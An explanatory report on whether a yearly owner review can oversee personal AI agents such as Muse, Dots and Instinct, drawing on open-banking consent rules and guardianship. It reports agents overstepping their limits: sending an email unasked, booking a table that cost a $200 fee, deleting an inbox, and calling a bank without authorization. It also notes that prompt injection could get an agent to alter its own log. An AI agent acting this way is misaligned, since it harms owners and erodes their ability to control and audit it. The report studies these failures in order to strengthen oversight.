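# Annual Human Review of Personal AI Agents: Can a Yearly Audit by the Owner Give Meaningful Oversight?

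## Personal AI agents and the idea of a yearly review

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts without waiting for an instruction at each step. It can answer mail, book travel and spend money in its owner's name. The owner is the person who gave the agent access and for whom it acts. If a company runs the software, that company is the provider, not the owner. A chatbot gives an answer but takes no further action. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an email from a coworker. A chatbot helps word the reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what its owner might want to say and send the reply itself.

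A personal AI agent does most of its work while the owner is busy with something else. An annual review would let the owner catch up by checking what the agent did and what it may do next. Whether this can count as oversight depends on how quickly someone has to find a fault and whether the owner can find it in the record at all.

"Agent" has no fixed legal meaning. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the European Union's AI Act never defines the word, and they describe agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things in the world (such as by sending an email or completing a payment) and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents range from systems that ask for confirmation every time to systems that never ask. The trouble for a household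 is that an agent taking unapproved steps with real effects can change something before the owner has looked.

### How an agent works between instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around it the harness. The harness supplies the model with tools and memory, handles passwords and other credentials, and contains whatever approval gates and monitoring the system has. They write the whole arrangement as

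S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system acts and U the person or institution that delegates authority to it. In a home, U is the owner, and E takes in the inbox, the bank and the restaurant's booking page. The people who receive the agent's emails appear nowhere in the formula: they feel the effects without having delegated anything. One consequence is that a model's quality tells an owner rather little about risk. Two agents built on the same model are quite different things to live with if one can only draft mail and the other can send it.

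The simplest trigger for an agent's work is a message from its owner. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page for a related feature, describes two others: a time set in advance and an event in a connected app, such as an incoming message. Once the owner has set up a task with an event trigger, other people's messages can start it.

The agent then works in a loop. The model proposes a step, the harness turns it into a call to a tool (a search, a calendar, a web browser), the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. Claiming a refund might take a dozen rounds, with steps such as finding the receipt in the inbox, looking up the current price, reading the shop's policy and filling in the form. Each round can add a line to the action log, which records what the agent did, when, with which tool and on whose instruction. An agent may also hand part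 of the job to a second agent, called a sub-agent. The log then has to connect the sub-agent's actions to the owner's original request. Otherwise, the owner could find a purchase in the log and be unable to tell why it was made.

An agent's access to accounts tends to outlast the task that required it. Before some actions, ChatGPT shows an approval prompt, which asks the owner to allow the action. According to OpenAI's help page on app permissions, the owner can decline, allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions on the same account, or choose "Always allow". The last option creates a standing permission, meaning access or authority that stays in force until someone withdraws it. An owner can grant one quickly in the middle of a task and then forget about it.

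The agent also has a memory, which is what it stores about its owner and past work and uses in later decisions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the company's agent begins with context from the owner's ChatGPT memory and learns how the owner likes to work. Zhu and Cai argue that memory is separate from permission, and that stored episodes, learned skills, resumable task records and lasting authority can each persist without the others. Clearing the agent's memory therefore doesn't withdraw any permission, and disconnecting an email account doesn't necessarily erase what the agent learned from it.

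### Muse, Dots and Instinct

Three consumer products made such agents familiar in the second half of 2026.

Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States. It runs on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in software, that holds both the agent and the user's data, and people reach it through its own app or WhatsApp. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information. Meta says Muse can use that access to send emails, book travel, sell a car, lower a bill and make payments, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* (Revell, 2026). *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse makes its own plan and proceeds once the user has authorized it, and that a separate agent named Sentinel checks that Muse does nothing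 online without approval.

OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are household tasks. In one, a dot notices that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

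Dots began as a feature for Pro subscribers, and on December 2 OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the wider release also gave Plus users in the US access to Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval, and let dots sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. The owner decides what a dot may do on its own. The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts.

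Instinct comes from a much smaller company, Spear Street Technology. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) calls the product an "autonomous personal assistant" and warns that completing a task may include engaging third parties on the user's behalf. Mark Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance in Sydney, uses it through iMessage, WhatsApp and email. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) lists duties that include a morning news brief, the inbox, bookings and commute warnings, along with suggestions Neely had not asked for. The post recommends the product with the line "Set it up once and let it run." That is a fair description of the appeal, but a yearly review would have to interrupt the habit of leaving the agent to run. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found Instinct exciting and slightly uncomfortable in about equal measure.

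### Two small failures

In the summer of 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that the AI agent Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. She described the email as innocuous. Another investor, Jason Yeh, told Instinct to look for restaurants with a free table for dinner. The agent reserved a table, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. TechCrunch and Forbes reported the stories. Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, retells them in *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026) to argue that agents need permission rules before they act.

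Neither case is a disaster, and two anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen, but they are useful because they are ordinary. In Vogel's telling, no attacker was involved in either. Each agent had access it needed for useful work and used it to take a step its owner had not asked for. Yeh asked for information, and the agent treated this as a request for a table. The security expert Hed Kovetz gave the same worry as a reason to avoid these products altogether, telling CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that agents could "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do".

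### Oversight before, during and after an action

A person can oversee an agent at three moments. Before an action, an approval prompt lets the owner refuse it. During the action, continuous monitoring automatically checks what the agent is doing and can block it or send an alert. Meta describes Sentinel as this kind of monitoring. After the action, someone can read the log.

For Yeh's dinner, a prompt that named the restaurant and the cancellation terms would have let him say no. A monitor could have compared the booking with his request, which was only to look, and held the booking back. A review that evening might have caught the reservation while cancelling was still free, depending on the restaurant's terms. A review the following summer would have found a $200 charge on an old card statement.

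Earlier oversight is therefore better, but it also has more drawbacks. Prompts interrupt people, and those who see too many stop reading them. Monitoring catches only faults that someone has described in advance or that a second system can recognise. Reading the log afterwards interrupts nothing and lets the owner see patterns that no single prompt would reveal, such as a slow rise in spending, but by then any harm has already happened.

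All three can be judged by whether they allow meaningful oversight, which here requires that a person can see what happened, understand it, and change the outcome in time. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control. The same caution applies to the availability of a log.

To see what an agent has done, its owner needs a sufficiently detailed record. Vogel describes a simulated crisis that EqualAI ran with senior executives, in which the mock company's audit trails were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done. A household with no technical staff is unlikely to do better unless the provider supplies a good log. To understand the agent's actions, the owner also needs context, such as what prompted each one. An entry reading "email sent, 14:02" is accurate but nearly useless to an owner who cannot tell why the email was sent.

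The third condition is the hardest for a yearly review to meet. Stanton saw the email and presumably understood it, but it had already been sent. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect after discovering it. Vogel rightly distinguishes a mistaken purchase, which a shop may refund, from an intimate disclosure, which no one can take back. A yearly review comes too late for every disclosure made since the last one, but it may still be in time to correct ongoing problems, such as an unwanted subscription, false information in the agent's memory, or a permission the owner would no longer grant.

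### Two jobs for one review

A yearly review could serve either of two purposes, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating them as one. The owner could audit past conduct by checking the log for actions the agent should not have taken. Or the owner could renew or withdraw the agent's authority by deciding which accounts, permissions and spending limits to keep.

In an audit, the owner searches a long record for a few bad entries, and the audit succeeds only if the owner finds them. Renewal involves a much shorter list, and the owner can act on it without discovering any wrongdoing. For example, the owner might notice that the agent has had access to a bank account for eleven months and used it once, and revoke that access.

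Renewal also depends on what happens when the owner does nothing. In the strict sense, reauthorization means that the old permission lapses unless the owner grants it again. If the owner forgets the date, the agent stops working, which is inconvenient but safe. If permissions instead continue by default, the agent carries on as before when the owner forgets, and the review has no effect.

An owner's decision to withdraw access or data also has to take effect. Vogel cites TechCrunch's report that one person testing Instinct could not get his data deleted and that another received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. An owner who switches something off at the yearly review may want to check the next day that it is off.

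No law or major framework appears to require a private owner to do either job. The EU's AI Act places its duties on providers and on "deployers", whom it defines as those who use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Nannini and colleagues add that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. In the United States, the best-known framework is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and written for organisations.

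There also seems to be no named proposal for a yearly review by the owner of a personal agent. Vogel's recommendations for household assistants are fairly similar in spirit. They call for narrow permissions, a responsible party named in advance, independent testing and the reporting of failures. But Vogel wants the testing to be continuous, because models change constantly, and gives most of the work to companies. The evidence on how well a yearly review would work is therefore indirect.

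### An example household

Some arithmetic will help later, and it needs a household to be about. Suppose that one owner has one agent, which handles mail, the calendar, shopping and bills, and that the agent's log grows by 50 actions a day. Most are trivial: a message read, a price checked, a reminder moved. Over a year that makes

50 × 365 = 18,250 logged actions.

Suppose also that 10 of these were harmful, meaning only that the owner would have stopped them if asked. One might be a fee like Yeh's, another a private detail sent to the wrong person. Harmful actions would then make up one in every 1,825, or about 0.055% of the log, and occur about once every five weeks on average.

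The figures for this household are illustrative, not measured, and a real agent could easily log ten times as many actions or do no harm all year. The example shows the difficulty of reviewing a very long list in which only a handful of entries matter and those entries may look no different from the rest.

### Three views

Supporters of yearly renewal argue that an agent's authority over a person's accounts should expire unless the owner reviews and renews it. Supporters of continuous monitoring reply that agents act too fast for scheduled reviews, so automatic checks have to catch faults as they happen. A third group would put the duty on providers, arguing that the companies that build and run these agents can see and fix faults that an owner cannot.

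## The case for a yearly review by the owner

An agent's standing permissions accumulate over time. An owner might connect the calendar for a trip in March and the bank account to dispute a single charge, and by December the agent may hold a dozen permissions that each made sense when granted but that the owner could not list from memory. If every permission expires a year after the owner last confirmed it, an unneeded one can remain for at most twelve months, instead of for as long as the account exists.

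Only the owner knows what the owner now wants. Suppose a woman tells her agent in January to share her calendar with her partner, and the couple separate in June. Every later update to the shared calendar matches her instruction, so a monitor that compares actions with instructions would not stop it. The provider can't see the problem either, because nothing has malfunctioned. She would notice it immediately if something made her look at the list of permissions she has given the agent.

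Renewing permissions once a year also takes little time. The example household's agent logs 18,250 actions a year, and its owner would need about 25 hours to approve them one by one at five seconds each. If the agent holds 20 standing permissions, spending two minutes on each would take 40 minutes a year. These numbers are invented, but the gap would remain large even if they were well off. Searching the log for faults would take far longer than the 40 minutes needed for renewal. A set date also makes one person answerable, whereas an owner with only a vague duty to keep an eye on an agent can neglect it all year without failing on any particular day.

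### The one-year limit in American financial data law

The closest legal precedent comes from open banking, in which many people let a budgeting app or a lender read their bank transactions. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on how such companies, which it calls third parties, may get and keep that access.

eCFR's *Authorized Third Parties*, part of the government's online code of regulations, sets out the procedure. Before collecting any data, the third party must give the consumer a separate disclosure that states the names of the third party and the bank, the product the consumer asked for, the categories of data, the expected duration and how to revoke access. Once the consumer signs it, the third party may collect data for at most one year from that date. To continue, it must get a new authorization in the same way by the anniversary.

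If the consumer does nothing, the company must stop collecting data. It must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, unless it still reasonably needs that data to provide the product the consumer requested. The same applies if the consumer revokes access partway through the year, which must be as easy as granting it.

The CFPB's reasons fit personal agents closely. People stop using a service and forget that it still has access. Some delete an app from their phone and believe they have cut it off, while the company keeps collecting their data. Their needs may also change in ways the company cannot see. But the agency accepted that some services, such as bill payment, need long-term access that their customers want them to have, and that frequent requests would get in the way, so it settled on a year.

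It called the yearly limit a "helpful backstop" and did not expect it to be enough on its own. Throughout the year, the company may collect, use and keep only the data reasonably necessary for the requested product, so a lender that needs data for one credit decision has to stop long before the year ends. The precedent therefore supports yearly renewal as one layer of protection among several.

The rule covers the collection of data, but an agent can also spend money and send mail. A forgotten permission to act is more dangerous than a forgotten permission to read, so the case for letting it expire is stronger. But an agent that can act can also do far more damage within the permitted year than one that can only read. An agent that signs in with its owner's password, as OpenAI's dots now can, might never go through the authorization procedure.

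The CFPB refused two changes that companies asked for, both of which would be much worse for agents than for budgeting apps. According to the CFPB, some companies wanted an authorization to last as long as the customer was actively using the product, and others wanted each payment to count as a new authorization. The first idea is fairly sensible for a budgeting app, since someone who opens it every morning presumably still wants it. But an always-on agent is in use every day whether or not its owner remembers it. Under the second idea, an agent would extend its own authority whenever it spent its owner's money.

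### Where the rule stands

A federal court in Kentucky has put the rule on hold in a lawsuit that Forcht Bank filed in October 2024, according to DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025). The CFPB's new leadership also wanted a different rule. In July 2025 the agency asked the court to pause the lawsuit while it prepared a rewrite, as Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* describes, and in August it asked for public comments. It also planned to postpone the compliance deadlines, the first of which was in mid-2026.

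That request for comments, the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), reopened four issues: who may act as a consumer's representative, who pays for access, data security and data privacy. NASCUS lists these issues in *CFPB Summary the Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, written for state credit union supervisors. The one-year limit is not among them, although a rewrite on privacy grounds could still change it.

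The CFPB has made slow progress since then. In January 2026 it dropped a plan for a quicker interim rule and returned to the full process of notice and comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). In August 2026 it sent a proposed replacement to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The contents were not public, but the blog expected third parties' obligations to survive in some form. Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, but the CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026, so we don't yet know whether the one-year limit will survive. The 2024 text, including the limit, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

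Even on the original schedule, the first compulsory renewals would not have come until mid-2027. The rule's design is carefully argued, but it provides no evidence about what Americans do when the year ends.

### Why lapse by default differs from a reminder

Some commenters asked the CFPB to let companies simply notify customers that collection was continuing, so that silence would count as a yes.

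The choice between such a notice and a lapse matters most for the owners who pay the least attention, because their permissions are the most likely to be out of date. A reminder in a crowded inbox changes nothing for them. The provider has little reason to make the reminder noticeable, because an owner who misses it remains a customer. If permission lapses, the provider loses that customer unless it gets an answer, so it will try hard to get one and may try too hard. Commenters asked for limits on pop-ups, the number of requests, and threatening or misleading wording. The CFPB required only that companies ask "in a reasonable manner", and it treated conformity to an industry standard as one sign that they had.

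People already deal with one kind of lapse, the expiry of a payment card. As the CFPB pointed out, the holder then has to enter the new details into every service that charges the card. This is a nuisance, but it is also when people discover what they have been paying for.

A lapse in an agent's authority can itself do harm. If an agent has been paying the rent and its authority expires while its owner is in hospital, the rent is late. When a customer of a budgeting app renews late, the company can fetch up to two years of past data to fill the gap, but a late renewal can't undo a missed payment. One data company asked for 13 months instead of 12 because people use products such as tax software on a cycle that may run slightly over a year. An agent's permission to fetch tax documents could likewise expire a week before the only week in which anyone needs it. A yearly review can still work,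 but the provider would have to ask for renewal well before the expiry date and tell the owner which scheduled tasks depend on the answer.

### Authority in fixed periods

Software can enforce a lapse without relying on a company to honour it. One attempt is *ERC-8370*, a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts. It defines mandates for AI agents, which are limits stored in a contract and passed down to any sub-agent the agent creates.

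The governing principle is that nothing ever relaxes. A sub-agent's limits may be tighter than its parent's but never looser, and an expiry date never moves later. Renewal is awkward under this principle, because moving an expiry date later is exactly what renewal does. The drafter's proposed solution is to fix three values for good when the agent is created: the length of one period, the number of periods and, as a result, the final end date. If an agent starts at time t₀ with N periods of length L, then

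final end = t₀ + N × L.

The agent's authority initially lasts for one period. Each renewal extends it by exactly one more period, but never past a fixed final end date. With one-year periods and a maximum of three, the agent stops after a year if the owner doesn't respond. Even if the owner renews every time, a new grant is needed after three years. The drafter compares this to paying monthly rent on a three-year lease, where the tenant may leave early but may not stay for a fourth year.

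The person renewing the agent can only answer yes or no, and cannot grant a longer term after a good year. This guards against the agent gradually gaining authority with each year that passes without problems. An owner who wants the agent to run past its final date must create a new agent, which leaves a dated record of the decision.

A bare yes or no is also easy to click without thinking. The CFPB was worried about this and refused to allow streamlined renewals because it thought people need to see the full disclosure again to stay informed and in control. The Ethereum draft restricts what anyone can grant. A household agent could combine that restriction with a full disclosure at each renewal.

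The Ethereum version remains a proposal. In the contract deployed so far, a setting meant to require renewal has no effect, as the drafter acknowledges. Testing also found a flaw in the principle itself. Each sub-agent's allowance came out of its parent's cap, but the sub-agent's own counter started at zero, so three generations of agents with a cap of 100 could reach a total of 300. The draft now includes a warning that limiting the total requires charging every ancestor, not just the parent. An owner who renews a spending limit each year would want to know whether it covers only one agent or its descendants as well.

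### Lost users and reflex clicks

Companies that depend on access to bank data have objected that people do not renew it. In *Authorization or Annoyance*, Jane Barratt calls the American rule "a blunt force instrument". Barratt is an executive at MX, a financial data company, and co-chairs the board of the Financial Data Exchange, an industry standards group. She expects some customers to miss the request and lose both the service and its accumulated history. She suspects others will grant access by habit, the way people click "I Agree" on terms they have not read.

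Britain used to have a stricter rule, which required customers who let an outside app read their bank account to log in to the bank again every 90 days. Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports that one trade association told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, that apps were losing around 20 to 40% of customers at the 90-day mark. The CFPB cites a second trade association's range of 35 to 87%. A small American firm also told the CFPB that only 0.32% of the users it prompted to reconnect their bank accounts did so.

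These losses compound. If an app lost 20% of its remaining customers every 90 days, it would have 41% left after four renewals, or about a year. If it lost 40% each time, it would have 13% left. A single yearly renewal with the same loss rates would leave 60 to 80%. This comparison is rough, because the least interested customers probably leave first, so later losses should be smaller. The loss rate at a yearly renewal could also be lower because, as the CFPB observes, a yearly request is less of a burden, or higher because fewer people will still be using the product after a year than after 90 days.

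The figures come from an industry that loses business whenever access lapses. TrueLayer, Yolt and Yapily, three firms whose services depended on such access, all welcomed the end of the 90-day bank login, according to Open Banking Expo. Banks and credit unions, which were among the main supporters of the American one-year limit, also had an interest, because they compete with many of the apps it would cut off. *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, a submission to the European Banking Authority, calls Europe's 90-day rule anticompetitive because only the outside firms lose access when a customer fails to renew. Many of the consumer advocates who commented on the American proposal were also critical of a maximum period, and their criticism is harder to discount because they had no obvious customers to lose.

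The figures don't distinguish people who wanted to leave from people who wanted to stay but missed the message. People miss emails about things they value, and the European submission describes renewals that failed because the bank's own systems were not working. The CFPB is therefore too quick to treat failure to renew as a sign that customers did not value the service enough to spend a little time on it. But it was right that its critics had no evidence that people who want access to continue would fail to renew it once a year. A review meant for oversight should also cause some of this loss. When an owner has forgotten an agent and its access ends, the review has worked, even though that owner appears in the attrition figures as a lost customer.

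Britain's reform is better evidence than its attrition rates. From 26 March 2022, Linklaters notes, banks no longer had to demand the repeated login. Customers must still reconfirm their consent, but they now do so directly with the app, according to OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021). The FCA had seen the complaints about lost customers and decided to remove the login requirement, but it still wanted people to decide every 90 days whether to continue, so that they would not be "unwittingly sharing data". Open banking has more than 16 million active users in Britain by the FCA's count, so asking for consent repeatedly has evidently not put an end to it, though the total does not show how many of them share data continuously.

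None of this measures how often customers approve requests without reading them. High attrition doesn't rule that out, since half the customers might never see the request while the other half approve it unread. Asking once a year instead of four times should help a little, but an owner whose 20 permissions all come up for renewal on the same day will probably give the last few less thought than the first. Barratt would vary the requirement with the sensitivity of the data and how actively the customer uses the service. Sensitivity is a good guide for agents too, since access to a bank account deserves a fresh decision more than access to a weather app does. Activity is a poor guide because an agent can be busy all year without its owner thinking about it.

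Regulators may soon have to decide how rules on consent, authentication and liability apply to payments that AI agents make. The UK government asks whether these rules need updating in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026).

### Guardians who report to a court

Guardianship is an older example of yearly reporting. When an adult can no longer manage their own affairs, an American court can appoint a guardian, who typically has to report to the court each year on the person's welfare or money. Like a personal agent, a guardian acts for someone else with broad authority and little supervision. Courts rely heavily on these reports because a judge could not approve every routine decision.

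A guardian, though, answers to a judge who has no stake in the outcome and can demand receipts or appoint somebody else. The owner of an agent has to be both the protected person and the judge. This has one advantage, since an owner can notice missing money and act on it the same day, which a person under guardianship often cannot do. But a court can summon a guardian who misses the deadline, while nobody does this to an owner who skips a review, and the people who receive the agent's emails cannot find out whether the review took place. Lapse by default partly makes up for this, because the agent stops without a review even if nobody presses the owner to do one.

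Guardianship also shows how a yearly report can fail. The guardian writes the report, much as an agent might summarise its own year, and can leave out embarrassing facts. The report protects people only if the court reads it and follows up. Without counts of how many reports courts receive, read and act on, guardianship shows how to assign a yearly duty but is weak evidence that the duty works.

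## What a yearly review would have to cover

An agent's account of its own year, like a guardian's report, is worth little without supporting records, and the owner has to see those records before deciding what to renew. A full review would therefore have nine steps. The owner would list the agents, list what each can access, reread their instructions, and inspect their memory. The owner would then go through what the agents spent, agreed to and sent, note what the provider changed, collect known errors and complaints, and test that withdrawn access stops. The last step would be to renew, narrow or end each authority.

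It helps if the owner first checks that no bill is due that day and then pauses the agent, so that the record doesn't grow while they read it. Owners can pause one of OpenAI's dots with the Pause command in its profile, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's help pages by the security site Xcelcor.

### Agents and what they can reach

An owner may have more agents than they remember. They can look for them in card statements, the list of apps connected to an email account, the contacts in a messaging app and the software an employer supplies. OpenAI lets people with a Business seat create a dot in their employer's workspace, so someone who remembers setting up one dot at home may have a second at work that reads different mail. If a product the owner gave up months ago is still connected, the owner should remove the connection from the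 email account and close the account with the provider. Sub-agents are harder to list. Unless a registry of agents one day lists them, an owner will find them only if they appear in the log.

In the second step, the owner should also check the settings of the email account, the bank and the shops, because the agent's own settings page can understate how much the agent can reach. When someone links Google Workspace to Instinct, what may look like one connection gives the company access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. For each account, the owner should write down whether the agent can only read or can also act, when it last did so, and how much it may spend.

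The review would have to list saved logins separately. After an owner approves a login, a dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires, so one approval can cover many visits. The review would also have to question spending limits far above anything the agent has needed. If the largest payment all year was $180, a limit of $2,000 only increases how much a mistake could cost.

### Instructions and memory

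Standing instructions include rules the owner has written (called Custom Rules in dots), scheduled tasks, tasks triggered by incoming messages, and any text files the agent reads before it starts work. The owner looks for instructions that no longer fit, such as one to share a calendar with a former partner, and for instructions that contradict each other.

Even an expert can miss something when reviewing an agent's setup. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted a large part of her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier material to make room for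 more. During compaction, the agent lost her original instruction. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its instruction files, but thought she might have missed one.

Rereading instructions once a year would not have solved either problem. Any restriction that matters a great deal should therefore be enforced through the agent's permissions. An agent without permission to delete mail can't delete it, even if it has lost the instruction not to.

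An agent's memory can go wrong even when every entry is true. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that notices that its owner goes to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings. It starts reserving a table whenever the calendar looks full, although the owner is trying to drink less. They also ask whether a colleague or spouse could add an entry, such as a note that the owner likes short replies, without the owner knowing.

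To judge such entries, an owner has to know where they came from. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report on AI memory that people can carry between products, recommends that every entry include its source, date and a level of confidence. It also recommends keeping what the user declared strictly separate from what the model inferred, and logging every access to the memory and every change. An owner with such a memory could go straight to the old inferences. If the note about Jonathan rested on three emails he wrote from a taxi in February, he could quickly find that out and delete it.

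Wholesale deletion has its own dangers. Frazier and Joseph describe an owner who tells the agent to forget a peanut allergy for privacy, forgets doing so, and months later eats a spring roll with peanut sauce that the agent ordered. Correcting entries one at a time is safer, but not every product allows it. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI tells users that they "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops it from sharing with the dot, but the dot keeps what it already has. Komando (2026) warns in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* that ChatGPT's own Memory Summary may also leave things out. Kin, a smaller assistant, is better designed, and its help page explains how to delete a single memory and export all of them.

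According to OpenAI, removing one fact from ChatGPT can mean removing it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps. The company says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Some uses of data can't be reversed. Instinct lets people opt out of having their information train its AI models, but the choice applies only from then on, and the company may keep using models it has already trained. (It says it doesn't train on data from Google Workspace.) An owner who cares about this is better off opting out on the first day than waiting for the first yearly review.

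### Money, contracts and messages

The fifth step takes the longest. The best place to start checking payments is the bank or card statement, because the agent can't edit it. The owner matches each payment to a request or a standing instruction, and a payment that matches neither is about the clearest sign of a problem that a review can find. Contracts are easier to miss, since an agent can enter into one by ticking a box. A free trial may cost nothing until it becomes a subscription, and a booking may have a cancellation fee, as Yeh's did. The owner can cancel any contracts still in force, ask for refunds and remove the stored card.

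To review messages, the owner can check the sent folder for unfamiliar recipients, private details and unintended promises. The folder isn't a complete record, because an agent with permission to delete mail can delete sent mail, and phone calls don't appear there. Vogel mentions an agent that called a bank to file a complaint without authorization. The owner can't unsend a message, but can still correct a false statement or warn the person whose details the agent disclosed.

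None of these records shows what the agent failed to do. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, predicts a new excuse for unanswered email: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." An agent that wrongly treats a message as unimportant may leave only an entry saying that it read the message, which looks like all the other entries. The owner will probably first hear about the mistake from the person who never got a reply.

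### What the log has to hold

Besides the time, the tool and the owner's instruction, each log entry should give the account, the recipient, the amount or exact words, and the result. It should also identify any schedule or incoming message that triggered the action, the permission that allowed it, any memory entry the agent relied on, any sub-agent involved and the model version. Yeh, for example, could recognise the fault from the log alone only if the entry quoted his request as well as recording the table and the fee.

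Some of the records a yearly review would need already exist for organisations. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* describes records of the requests ChatGPT sends to a connected app, the responses, and when a user connected or disconnected the app. But it describes them as available to authorized administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, not as a feature for people with personal plans.

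A log that the agent can edit is weak evidence. The agent might remove entries without any intent to deceive, by clearing out old files to save space or overwriting a failed attempt with the successful one. An attacker might also hide an instruction in an email that gets the agent to alter the log. OpenAI says its defences reduce this kind of attack, called prompt injection, but do not eliminate it. The owner can't tell a shortened log from the log of a quiet month, so the harness should record each action as it passes through and store the entries where the agent can't change or delete them.

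If the agent misunderstood a request, its own summary of the year will probably repeat the misunderstanding. The agent that booked Yeh's table could truthfully have listed "dinner reserved" among its completed tasks. A summary can also leave out important information. Compaction is itself a kind of summary, and in Yue's case it dropped the most important instruction. An owner can still pick items from the summary and check them against the bank statement, but can't tell from it whether the agent did anything else.

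Privacy is a good reason not to keep a complete log. Frazier and Joseph point out that the longer an agent's memories last, the more likely it is that someone will misuse, subpoena or steal them. A year of everything an agent read would reveal much of its owner's private life. A sensible compromise would be to keep the basic facts of every action for at least a year, but to keep the full content only of payments and outgoing messages, and not of things like newsletters the agent read.

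### How long the record lasts

Dots come closest to having a log an owner could use. Their Activity view, added on December 2, lists what the dot is doing and has done, and the owner can select a task to see each step. Xcelcor advises checking the view once a week but doesn't say how long entries stay there. According to ConductAtlas, a site that explains companies' privacy terms, ChatGPT users can download their data with the Export Data button in the Data Controls settings. An owner would have to open the exported file to find out whether it includes the dot's activity.

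Other products keep different records. According to Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard*, the history of a personal Copilot account consists of what the user typed and what Copilot replied. A transcript of conversations can't show an email that an agent sent at night in response to another email. Magic Mirror Security, a security company, reports that OpenAI's Atlas browser keeps summaries of web pages for up to seven days, and that OpenAI deletes the raw content of the pages as soon as it has summarised them.

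An owner can also destroy evidence by deleting old chats. Magic Mirror Security reports that OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Archived chats stay in the account, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*, so anyone planning a yearly review is better off archiving old conversations than deleting them.

A yearly audit is impossible if the record lasts 30 days. In the example household, the owner would sit down to review 18,250 actions and find

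50 × 30 = 1,500

of them, or about 8%. If the ten harmful actions fell evenly through the year, the owner could expect fewer than one to be among them (10 × 30/365 ≈ 0.8). The security firm Manifold keeps a public list of agent failures, and Vogel reports that the median incident on it took 70 days to come to light. Many of those incidents may have little in common with household errands, but a 30-day log would have been useless for investigating how most of them began.

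Owners could get around a short retention period by exporting the record regularly, if the provider allows it. With a 30-day record, a monthly export would miss a day in every 31-day month, so the owner would have to save a copy every four weeks, 13 times a year. Few people will keep that up by hand. A provider that wants its customers to review a year's work should keep a year's record, plus a month or two for customers who review late.

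### Changes, errors and complaints

An agent may change between the owner's approval and the yearly review. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that dots launched at the end of September on a model called GPT-6 Astra, less than a day after OpenAI had delayed its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Two versions of a model can evidently differ enough for a company to release one and hold back the other, so an owner would want to know when the model changes. Nine weeks after the launch, dots could sign in to websites with saved passwords, so an owner who had let a dot browse freely in September might, by December, also be letting it into their accounts.

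Terms of service also change. *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* (Collins, 2026) reports that anger over bans connected with Antigravity, Google's AI coding product, pushed Google to rewrite its terms, and that Gemini users worried they could lose twenty years of email over one AI mistake. Instinct promises to make reasonable efforts to notify users, for example by email, of material changes to how it uses or discloses their information. That email would arrive in the inbox the agent is sorting, so the owner should tell the agent never to archive messages from its own provider.

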